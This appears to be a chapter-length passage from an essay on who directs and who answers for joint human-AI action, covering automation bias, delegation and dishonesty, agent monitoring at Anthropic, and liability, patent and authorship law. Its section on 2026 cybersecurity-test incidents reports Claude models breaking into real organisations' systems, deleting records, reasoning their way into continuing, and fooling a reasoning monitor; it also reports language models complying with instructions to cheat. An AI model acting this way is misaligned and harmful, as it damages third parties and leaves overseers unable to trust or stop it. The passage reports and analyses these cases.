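Most accounts of shared action described so far assume that a person is in charge. Noller holds that people supply an AI system's purposes, and Nyholm counts a machine as supervised only if someone can stop it or take over. In the clinic, the manager set the savings target, the system picked the suppliers, and the manager could have withdrawn its access to the account. But whether people direct the AI systems they use is an empirical question. Someone may set the goal without choosing the means or being able to intervene.

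Researchers who study how people use computers separate goals from means. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, reviewed 134 papers on people who write, draw or design with AI. They use "agency" for intentionally starting an action towards a goal, and "control" for the concrete means of carrying it out. A manager who types one instruction and leaves the rest to the AI has agency in this sense but very little control.

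### Automation bias

People often accept a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence, even when an AI system only gives advice and seems to leave the decision to them. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, such as when clinic staff overlook an empty shelf because the stock software gave no warning. It also leads to errors of commission, such as when they approve a supplier that has let them down twice, because the software ranked it first.

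In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students carry out simulated flight tasks. Half of the students had a computer that pointed out events they had to respond to, and the other half had only the instruments. When the computer missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although their instruments showed that it was wrong.

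Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

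Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. Every doctor could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given sound advice.

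In all three experiments, the researchers set the task and the software proposed an answer, which people could always reject but often didn't. The right to overrule a machine is therefore weaker evidence of control than it seems, especially for someone like the clinic manager, who has less time and less relevant training than a radiologist.

### Does adding a person improve the decision?

It is reasonable to follow good advice. Suppose the clinic's system recommends the better of two suppliers for 90 out of 100 orders. A manager who accepts every recommendation makes the right choice 90 times. A more careful manager, who makes more of the decisions independently, catches 5 of the 10 mistakes but also overrules 9 of the good recommendations, and so makes the right choice only 86 times.

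*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

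- Where the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%.
- Where people were better alone, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

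A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose among options. When they created something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Most of these experiments used systems that gave a fixed prediction. People can question a language model, but that doesn't necessarily help. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would. Users often left out important symptoms, and some didn't use a correct suggestion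 when they got one.

This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, because the person stayed in control but failed to use the machine's knowledge. The models in that study are now old, and a newer one may be better at asking for the missing symptoms. But such a model would decide which questions to ask, so the improvement would come partly from moving decisions from the user to the model.

These findings also give firms a reason to remove people from decisions where the machine is more accurate, as Gwern predicted firms would. But accuracy isn't the only consideration. Researchers who score answers as right or wrong have to decide beforehand what counts as right, and in the clinic somebody still has to decide how much delay is compatible with good care.

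### Delegation and honesty

When people delegate a task, they no longer approve each answer, and this can change what they ask for. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the basic task, someone rolls a die and reports the number. Higher reports earn more money, and cheating is easy because nobody contradicts a false report.

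In one study of about 600 people, some reported their own dice rolls and others had a machine report for them. Those who delegated instructed the machine in different ways.

- **Explicit rules.** The participant stated what the machine should report for each possible roll, for example "if the die shows 2, report 2".
- **Training data.** The participant chose which set of example reports the machine would learn from.
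- **A general goal.** The participant set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they wrote explicit rules, and only 12% to 16% when they set a general goal. People who chose training data also cheated more than those who wrote rules. Other studies in the series let participants choose whether to delegate, and the pattern was the same.

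The natural explanation is that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. Somebody who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly miss that this is a lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit feels more like expressing a preference. The stakes were small, so we can't infer from the percentages how many managers would cheat on a tax return, but the difference between giving rules and setting goals is large enough to take seriously.

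Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model to carry out. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but most of the models complied, while most of the humans refused to cheat as fully as they were told to. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced the cheating, and a specific prohibition on cheating in the task worked better than a general reminder to be ethical. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so current ones might refuse more often.

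In the version with the dial, the participant set the goal and the software determined which false numbers to report. The participant gave the instruction before the reporting began, but could have prevented the lies by choosing a different setting. It would be odd to say they had lost control to the machine, since they may have chosen the vague instruction because of what it would produce. How much the vagueness should reduce their liability is a separate question.

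A clinic manager could do something similar by telling the purchasing system to "save 10%, whatever it takes". If the system then bought from a firm with forged safety certificates, the manager could truthfully say they never asked for that. A rule against buying from uncertified firms would remove the temptation and the excuse.

### Who controls a conversation?

People may also misjudge how much control they have. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied this in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* using Day, a chatbot they built on a language model. Over a month, 22 adults chatted with Day for about 75 hours in total. Participants decided when a chat began and ended, but they didn't know that the researchers had given Day a strategy for each conversation. In interviews afterwards, the researchers gradually revealed these strategies and the profiles that Day had built of its users.

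Participants noticed different things depending on Day's strategy. When Day kept returning to one topic and asking how that topic made them feel, they tended to see intentions behind its questions, and some felt pushed. When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they felt it was taking over. One participant said, "It has a mind of its own."

Yun and colleagues sort such moments by who seemed to be acting (the person, the AI or both together) and by whether they were forming an intention, carrying it out, adapting to the other's response, or setting limits. A person might set a limit with a one-word answer, and Day would then either drop the subject or keep asking about it. The researchers conclude that control emerged turn by turn and that neither side held all of it.

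That is a fair description of how the conversations felt, but it leaves out that the researchers set Day's goals. The participants who suspected an agenda were right, but the agenda was the researchers'. Day chose the words, and the participants could change the subject or leave, but they couldn't object to a strategy they had never heard of. A commercial chatbot might likewise steer a conversation towards a subscription, and a user who blamed the chatbot's personality would overlook the company's role.

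Learning the truth gave some participants a stronger sense of control but disenchanted others, who felt that they had now seen the puppet's strings. Yun and colleagues therefore recommend chatbots that reveal their goals when users ask. But a user who doesn't suspect an agenda has no reason to ask about it.

### Planning and execution in coding sessions

The largest body of evidence on who decides what comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's AI model Claude write and run programs. A second AI model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions. It classified each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change and which commands to run),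 and attributed it to the user or to Claude.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each user message. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per message.

More machine activity didn't always mean less human direction. A novice's message set off about five actions, while an expert's set off about 12. Anthropic counted 15% of novices' sessions as successes on its strictest measure, which required hard evidence such as a passed test, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. It seems that people who understand a problem can hand over more of the work because they can say clearly what they want. However, the AI model judged both expertise and success from the same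 transcripts, so users whose sessions went smoothly may have looked more expert than they were.

These figures support the idea that people supply the goals and AI supplies the means, but Claude still made roughly 30% of the planning decisions, and deciding what counts as finished is close to deciding what the goal is. Counting also treats all decisions as equal, when one choice about how to store patients' records may matter more than fifty about file names. And each decision has to be credited to one side, even when Claude proposed a plan and the user simply typed "yes", which is when automation bias would occur.

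This study analyzed only interactive sessions, in which users could interrupt at any point. Anthropic acknowledges that a substantial share of use isn't interactive, and people have the least opportunity to notice a mistake there.

### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees usually progress. A new employee fixes a fault somebody else has found. A more experienced one receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and designs the approach. The most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, but we can't tell from that figure which of these jobs it was doing.

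In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure that more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. None of the work was fully autonomous.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how the company arrived at the figure:

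1. It sampled internal work records, messages and documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks.
2. It organised these into 542 categories at different levels of detail.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the work in each category.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated how automated the work was, on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

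One step below full autonomy on this scale, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude had led under 1% of the work in February, so a large change would have shown up even in a rough measure. The exact figure is less certain because a model made by the company did the rating.

The scope of "leading" is also unclear. If people still write the high-level instructions, they set the goal and Claude chooses the means, much as in the clinic. But *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the shift from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. A system that chose that direction would be doing part of the senior employee's job, even if the company's overall aim stayed the same.

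Outside evidence on this is limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data that Anthropic provided and also interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI accounted for much of the increase. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The estimate is also about speed, which doesn't show who makes the decisions, because someone may get twice as much done with a good assistant and still decide what to do.

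Supervision is easier to quantify. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened each action before it happened. In a month, it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. According to IT之家, a second system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 went to a person.

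Machines therefore also do much of the intervening. This may still satisfy Nyholm's condition, because he counts engineers who monitor and update a machine as its supervisors. But those engineers see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and depend on software to choose which ones. The blocking rate is also hard to interpret, since a low rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything dangerous or that the software often failed to recognise dangerous actions.

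### The security incidents of 2026

Supervision failed in four incidents involving Claude models, all during tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them in July. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth and revised the company's account of the others.

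In each test, a model received a fictional scenario and instructions to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly, and the model could reach the real internet. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the exercise covered. The models then broke into real organisations' systems.

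| Model | How it interpreted the situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't | Uploaded harmful software to a public repository, from which outside systems installed it, and got into a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
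| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet examined in the same depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models had written that they were in a simulation, so it seemed that they had attacked real targets by mistake. The company later said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

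Its researchers had by then rerun the models from various points in the record with altered evidence. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue if it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped in the actual incident but carried on in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

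Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing (biased reasoning), and they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm (recklessness). The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic was judging its own products, but this judgement was harsher than its first, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

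In these incidents, people set the goal and the models chose how to pursue it. The company's staff and the partner that built the tests could have stopped the models, but they didn't know there was a reason to. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours with no human messages along the way. The fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August.

The company has since introduced monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and reports that these reliably catch such behaviour. A different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. This resembles automation bias with a machine as the supervisor, because the monitor relied on the account of the system it was supposed to check.

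### Does a bad choice of means reveal a purpose?

People often choose terrible means to ends that others have given them, so these incidents don't show that the models wanted something for themselves. A courier who is told to deliver a parcel by noon might drive through a park to do it. The courier has chosen badly, and perhaps criminally, but the deadline is enough to explain the choice without supposing that the courier also wanted to drive through the park.

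The same kind of explanation works for the models. Each harmful step in the incidents made sense as a way of retrieving the secret information, and when the internal research model recognised that its surroundings were real, it stopped the attack. If a model had been using the exercise as cover for some other project, we would expect at least some steps that didn't help with the exercise. As Shea points out, a system can also pursue something its makers didn't want without the purpose being its own.

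The biased reasoning is harder to explain away. When a person keeps finding reasons to believe what suits them, we usually infer that they want something, and Mythos 5 similarly kept finding reasons to continue. Copies of the model that saw a single piece of the evidence, without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. So something about being in the middle of the task affected how the model interpreted the evidence.

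A defender of the tool view can accept that the model had the goal of finishing the task. That goal is still tied to whatever people ask for, and developers train models to complete tasks. The developers wanted the model to finish within certain limits, but it behaved as if finishing mattered more than the limits. The fault is serious, but it lies in how the model pursued a goal that people gave it. This explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic found no single cause of the bias in the model's training, and the bias didn't increase as training went on.

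One finding fits the defender's account less well. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A person who behaved like this would seem to be protecting their reputation. The model could also have picked up the habit in training, where a confident defence may be rated higher than an admission of harm. Its answers were inconsistent in other ways too, so this is weak evidence for either explanation.

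Changing the task would provide better evidence. Suppose the clinic's purchasing system broke into a supplier's computer to find the lowest price the supplier would accept. The manager would have set the goal, but the system would have chosen a method that nobody at the clinic would have approved. To find out whether the system had a purpose of its own, an investigator could give it a job where suppliers' prices didn't matter, such as scheduling nurses' shifts. If it left the supplier alone, the savings target would explain the original break-in. If it kept breaking in, even though this made the shift schedule worse and nothing in its instructions or training accounted for it, the savings target would not be enough to explain its behavior.

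## Who is responsible for what people and AI systems do together?

If the clinic's purchasing system broke into a supplier's computer, the savings target might explain the break-in but wouldn't show who was to blame. The manager asked only for lower costs, the developer didn't program the system to break in, and nobody can punish software in a way that matters to it. Some philosophers conclude that no one would be responsible in such a case.

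### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. In 2007, Robert Sparrow used a similar argument against autonomous weapons. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't control or foresee everything it does, because it goes on changing after they have finished their work.
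3. Its users can't control or foresee everything it does either.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it isn't responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it. He argues that the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine are not answerable, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. The responsibility gap might also widen as AI improves. Kiener notes in *AI and Responsibility* that the best-performing systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand.

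Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an example of the problem. In 2016, Microsoft released it on Twitter, where it learned from users, and took it offline within a day because it was posting racist messages. Users had provoked the messages and no engineer had written them, but Microsoft accepted responsibility for not foreseeing that this could happen.

Microsoft was right to take responsibility for Tay. As in Nyholm's case of the randomising machine, people can be responsible for harm that they couldn't predict in detail, so the first premise is too strict if it requires control over each act and foresight of each harm. Anyone familiar with Twitter could have guessed what would happen to Tay, though not the exact words. The clinic manager couldn't have predicted that one particular box would arrive three days late, but could have foreseen that a system told to save money might choose a supplier that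 delivered late.

That leaves a smaller group of cases in which a machine causes a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, even though everyone took proper care. Köhler would call these accidents. Others think something is still missing. According to the philosopher David Gunkel, people can respond in three ways. They can keep treating machines as instruments, try to make machines into moral agents, or spread responsibility over the network of people and machines that produced the result.

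### Keeping the machine an instrument

If an AI system is an instrument, the people who made and used it are responsible for whatever it does. Bryson and Köhler both reason this way. An injured person then always has someone to hold responsible, and owners have a reason to be careful.

The difficulty is that someone may have to answer for harm they could not have prevented. This is acceptable if they only have to pay for the harm. Parents often pay for a window their child broke, even if they watched the child as closely as anyone could expect. But it would be unfair to blame them as if they had broken it themselves.

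### Making the machine a moral agent

Researchers in machine ethics try to build systems that apply moral rules or learn to recognise moral considerations. If they succeed, the systems should do less harm, but that would not make the systems able to answer for the harm they still do. A developer can retrain a system after a mistake, much as a mechanic adjusts a car's brakes, but this corrects the system without holding it accountable. Hakli and Mäkelä would add that a robot with engineered values could not be responsible however well it reasoned.

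Some philosophers accept that machines can't be responsible but call them moral agents anyway. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders hold that a program can be a moral agent because it is a source of good or harm. Alexis Fritz and colleagues object to this kind of view in *Moral Agency without Responsibility?* (2020), where they discuss Floridi, Deborah Johnson and Verbeek. They think we should reserve the terms "moral agent" and "moral agency" for human beings. If we use the same word for a person who can justify a decision and a program whose output influenced it, we can't properly describe what each contributed. They want separate terms for these two kinds of cause, though they don't deny that what computers do matters morally.

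Their objection is a good one. If "moral agent" means only "source of good or harm", a flood is a moral agent. But that isn't a reason to stop calling machines agents in List and Pettit's thinner sense. A dog is an agent in that sense, and few people think dogs should be put on trial for what they do.

### Spreading responsibility over a network

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, defend a version of the third response with an example from child psychiatry. Noah, a boy whose story is based on two research projects, learned to wash his hands carefully at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Five years later he can't stop, his hands hurt, and his family has rearranged the household around his rules. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and how well his skin conducts electricity. When his stress rises, the wristband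 gives him a gentle signal so that he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge to wash takes over.

Kropp and Renner call what happens next "co-agency", in which the people and the machine produce the action jointly. The example is well chosen because it doesn't divide into a free human and an automatic machine. Noah's washing was already automatic before anyone gave him a device, and the device is supposed to help him make conscious decisions again. His therapists also depend on things they only partly understand, such as how the sensors' data become a signal. They will understand even less if the wristband adjusts its own thresholds by machine learning.

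From this Kropp and Renner infer that we can't attribute responsibility to separate actors, whether human or digital. But they don't hand a share to the wristband. They point out that people can deliberately change a technology while the technology can't change itself, and that it is always people who authorise its introduction. (The first of these claims is harder to maintain for AI systems that write and revise software, but the second still holds for the clinic.) They then offer seven guidelines, which include

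- keeping the design open to revision, so that future patients don't have to fit old technical choices;
- continuing to check the calibration, since heart rate and skin conductance can give contradictory signals;
- looking for unwanted effects, such as a signal that interrupts Noah's sport or leaves him unable to notice his own stress;
- making sure that therapists can judge his progress without the sensor data.

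This is sensible advice, but it fits badly with the claim that responsibility belongs to no one in particular, because somebody has to check the calibration. If the thresholds are wrong for children, Noah's father can't take his complaint to a network. Kropp and Renner acknowledge that they don't offer a definitive answer on how to organise responsibility. The case supports the more modest conclusion that people and a device can produce an action jointly while each person has their own duties.

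### Too much responsibility?

Kiener builds on those separate duties and reaches the opposite conclusion from Matthias. He thinks that a great many people are responsible when AI does harm.

Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. An answerable person owes others, especially those who suffered the harm, an account of their reasons and conduct. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this answerability "strict" because the person need not have done anything wrong.

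Kiener's main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child despite having been as careful as anyone could ask. If the driver told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, we would find this callous. He owes them an explanation, an assurance that he took care, and some recognition of what has happened to them. Kiener explains this with John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something remains when we fail to do it. If you had good reason to take your children to the beach today and couldn't, you now have reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. In the same way, once the accident has happened, the driver's obligation to prevent it becomes an obligation to answer for it.

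Kiener then imagines two people behind the crash of a self-driving car. Carol designed software that speeds up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car accelerates and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan are both answerable because they contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against crashes. Testers, regulators and interface designers are answerable too if they contributed, but not someone whose faulty backup system would have caused the crash but never came into operation.

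Requiring an obligation stops responsibility from spreading without limit. The people whose online articles helped to train the clinic's language model contributed slightly to its choice of supplier. But they had no obligation to guard against late deliveries of dressings, so Kiener's condition gives no reason to hold them answerable.

Whether this closes the gap depends on what people thought was missing. A family that wants an explanation can get one, though it may be thin if the developer can't find out why the model did what it did. If the family wants someone to punish, they may still be disappointed, and Danaher's retribution gap remains. Kiener challenges his critics to show why we would still need blame once everybody who should answer does so. That challenge is fair if nobody was at fault, because there is nothing to punish. Kiener agrees that blame may be appropriate if the answers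 reveal that someone was careless.

### Does shared responsibility let everyone escape?

One worry is that when a dozen people are responsible, each can blame the other eleven. Kiener replies with Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not like a pie, where more people means smaller slices. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, neither is less responsible because the other also fired. On Kiener's view, someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer, but they are still answerable.

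This shows that "others were involved too" is a bad excuse, but not that the excuse will fail in practice. Kiener himself says that holding everyone answerable is hardly feasible, and that picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for somebody to volunteer, like the carmakers that promised to accept responsibility for their autonomous cars' collisions. People injured in those collisions can hold the carmakers to that promise without treating them unfairly.

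Kropp and Renner identify a different danger, one that exists before anything has gone wrong. Therapists, technicians and parents may each fail to feel responsible because they assume that someone else, or some institution, is taking responsibility.

A 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found evidence of a similar tendency. Students talked over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they alone could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were also listening. If five people each had a 31% chance of helping and acted independently, at least one would help about 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84), so the victim would be no better off with five listeners than with one. Likewise, a clinic that asked five people to monitor the purchasing system might get no more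 benefit than if it had asked one.

But numbers don't always have this effect. Richard Philpot and colleagues later studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Someone was more likely to step in when more people were present. People in a street can see whether anybody else is helping, which Darley and Latané's students couldn't do. This suggests that the clinic should make the checks visible and give each one to a named person. For instance, the storeroom manager could sign off the list of late deliveries every Monday, so that everyone can see if a check was missed and who was responsible for it.

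### Liability for harm

Legislators can set rules on responsibility before philosophers agree about it. In California, *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed this rule as Assembly Bill 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (*California § 1714.46*, 2025). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office explained the rule's purpose by referring to cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

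Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the ban as narrow but targeted. It is narrow because defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can't use the AI's independence as a defense but can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the AI did, which leaves Matthias's point about foresight for the court to consider.

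The European Union has gone further for harm caused by defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they judge whether it is defective. They may also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be sound. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, which is close to Zimmerman's view that sharing responsibility doesn't divide it.

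The directive has limits that matter for hybrid decisions. Only individuals, not businesses, can claim, and they can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data but not for purely financial losses. By default, a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so unforeseeable harm remains a hard case here too.

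### Inventors and authors

Patent and copyright law raise the opposite question of who benefits when something goes well. On 28 November 2025, the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced guidance from February 2024. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) reports that the office considers AI systems "analogous to laboratory equipment" and that only natural persons can be inventors.

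The 2024 guidance borrowed a test that courts use to decide whether someone is a joint inventor. According to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Scraps Biden-Era AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance* (2025), the patent office now considers this a mistake, because an AI system can't be an inventor and so can't be a joint one. The same standard now applies whether or not anyone used AI. Under that standard, according to Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, a natural person must have formed a definite and complete idea of the invention.

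The comparison with laboratory equipment is strained when an AI system supplies the solution itself. Suppose a chemist asks a system for a molecule that will block a certain enzyme, and it returns a structure that works. If a definite and complete idea of the invention has to include the structure, it is doubtful that any person had one before the system produced it. A microscope may help a scientist discover something, but it doesn't produce a finished invention. Because the rule treats the system as equipment, it may leave the invention without an inventor, creating a credit gap similar to the responsibility gap.

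In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court ruled that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The court relied mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act. For instance, the Act ties the length of copyright to the author's life, provides for the author's surviving family, and treats machines as tools where it mentions them. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had made and used the system, but he raised this argument too late for the court to decide it. The court did not rule out copyright for people who create something with AI's help. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

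### Who gets the credit for a proof?

Mathematicians have argued about the same question for much of 2026, without a statute to settle it. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In 6% of papers, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

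The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, holds that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really* quotes its recommendation that credit and responsibility should "continue to belong to humans" and reports that the mathematician Tim Gowers objects to this passage. Publishers mostly agree with the declaration. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which bars AI tools from authorship because they can't take responsibility for the work.

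People have found several ways round the rule:

- In February, four physicists published a paper with a fifth author, a product manager at OpenAI. The Morning Star reports that he appeared "on behalf of" ChatGPT, which in their view had made the key breakthrough.
- OpenAI signed its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, only with the company's name. One of its researchers told Computational Complexity that it would be wrong to single out the people at the end of the process.
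- Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, according to Quanta.

OpenAI defended its position when it presented ten further advances. In a statement reproduced in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, the company said that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness, but that its system had generated the arguments. It said that claiming human authorship would misrepresent what had happened. One of the people behind the Leiden Declaration summed up this position as "we take all responsibility and no credit" and found it very clever.

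Giving credit to an AI system also advertises the company that sells it, though the usual fear is that companies will take the credit themselves and leave the blame to the machine. When students at the California Institute of Technology planned an AI-assisted mathematics contest, thousands of people signed a letter against it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that they did so partly because they feared AI companies would take credit for students' efforts.

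The dispute is hard to settle because "author" has always meant both the person who had the ideas and the person who vouches for the result. These were nearly always the same person, so nobody had to choose between the meanings. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, defines the author in the second sense, as whoever can answer for the work. On this view, a writer who used AI throughout a book can still be its author, provided they understand it, can judge it and could have taken it in another direction.

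Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, regards AI as a tool and would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the mathematician worked it out by hand. Credit would go to what only the person could supply, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. This might be a good way to decide which research to fund, but it is a strange measure of what someone has done. We don't discount a marathon runner's achievement because a car can cover 42 kilometres faster. Under Guo's rule, a mathematician's credit for the same proof would also depend on which tools existed when somebody assessed it.

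Bjerre's test has its own difficulty with very large proofs. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude. The formal proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No one can answer for a proof that long by reading it, but a person can still confirm that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis and explain why the checking program deserves trust. That is enough to vouch for the result, but it isn't the same as having had the ideas. It would be more honest to state separately who vouches for a paper and where its main ideas came from than to use one list of names for both.

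### A legal rule is not evidence about machines

The patent office, the appeals court and most publishers treat AI as a tool, but this is weak evidence that it is one. A rule is evidence for a fact only if its makers would probably have made a different rule had the fact been different. If a language model turned out to have purposes of its own, the Copyright Act would still measure the length of copyright by a human life, and California's legislature would have even more reason to stop companies from blaming the AI.

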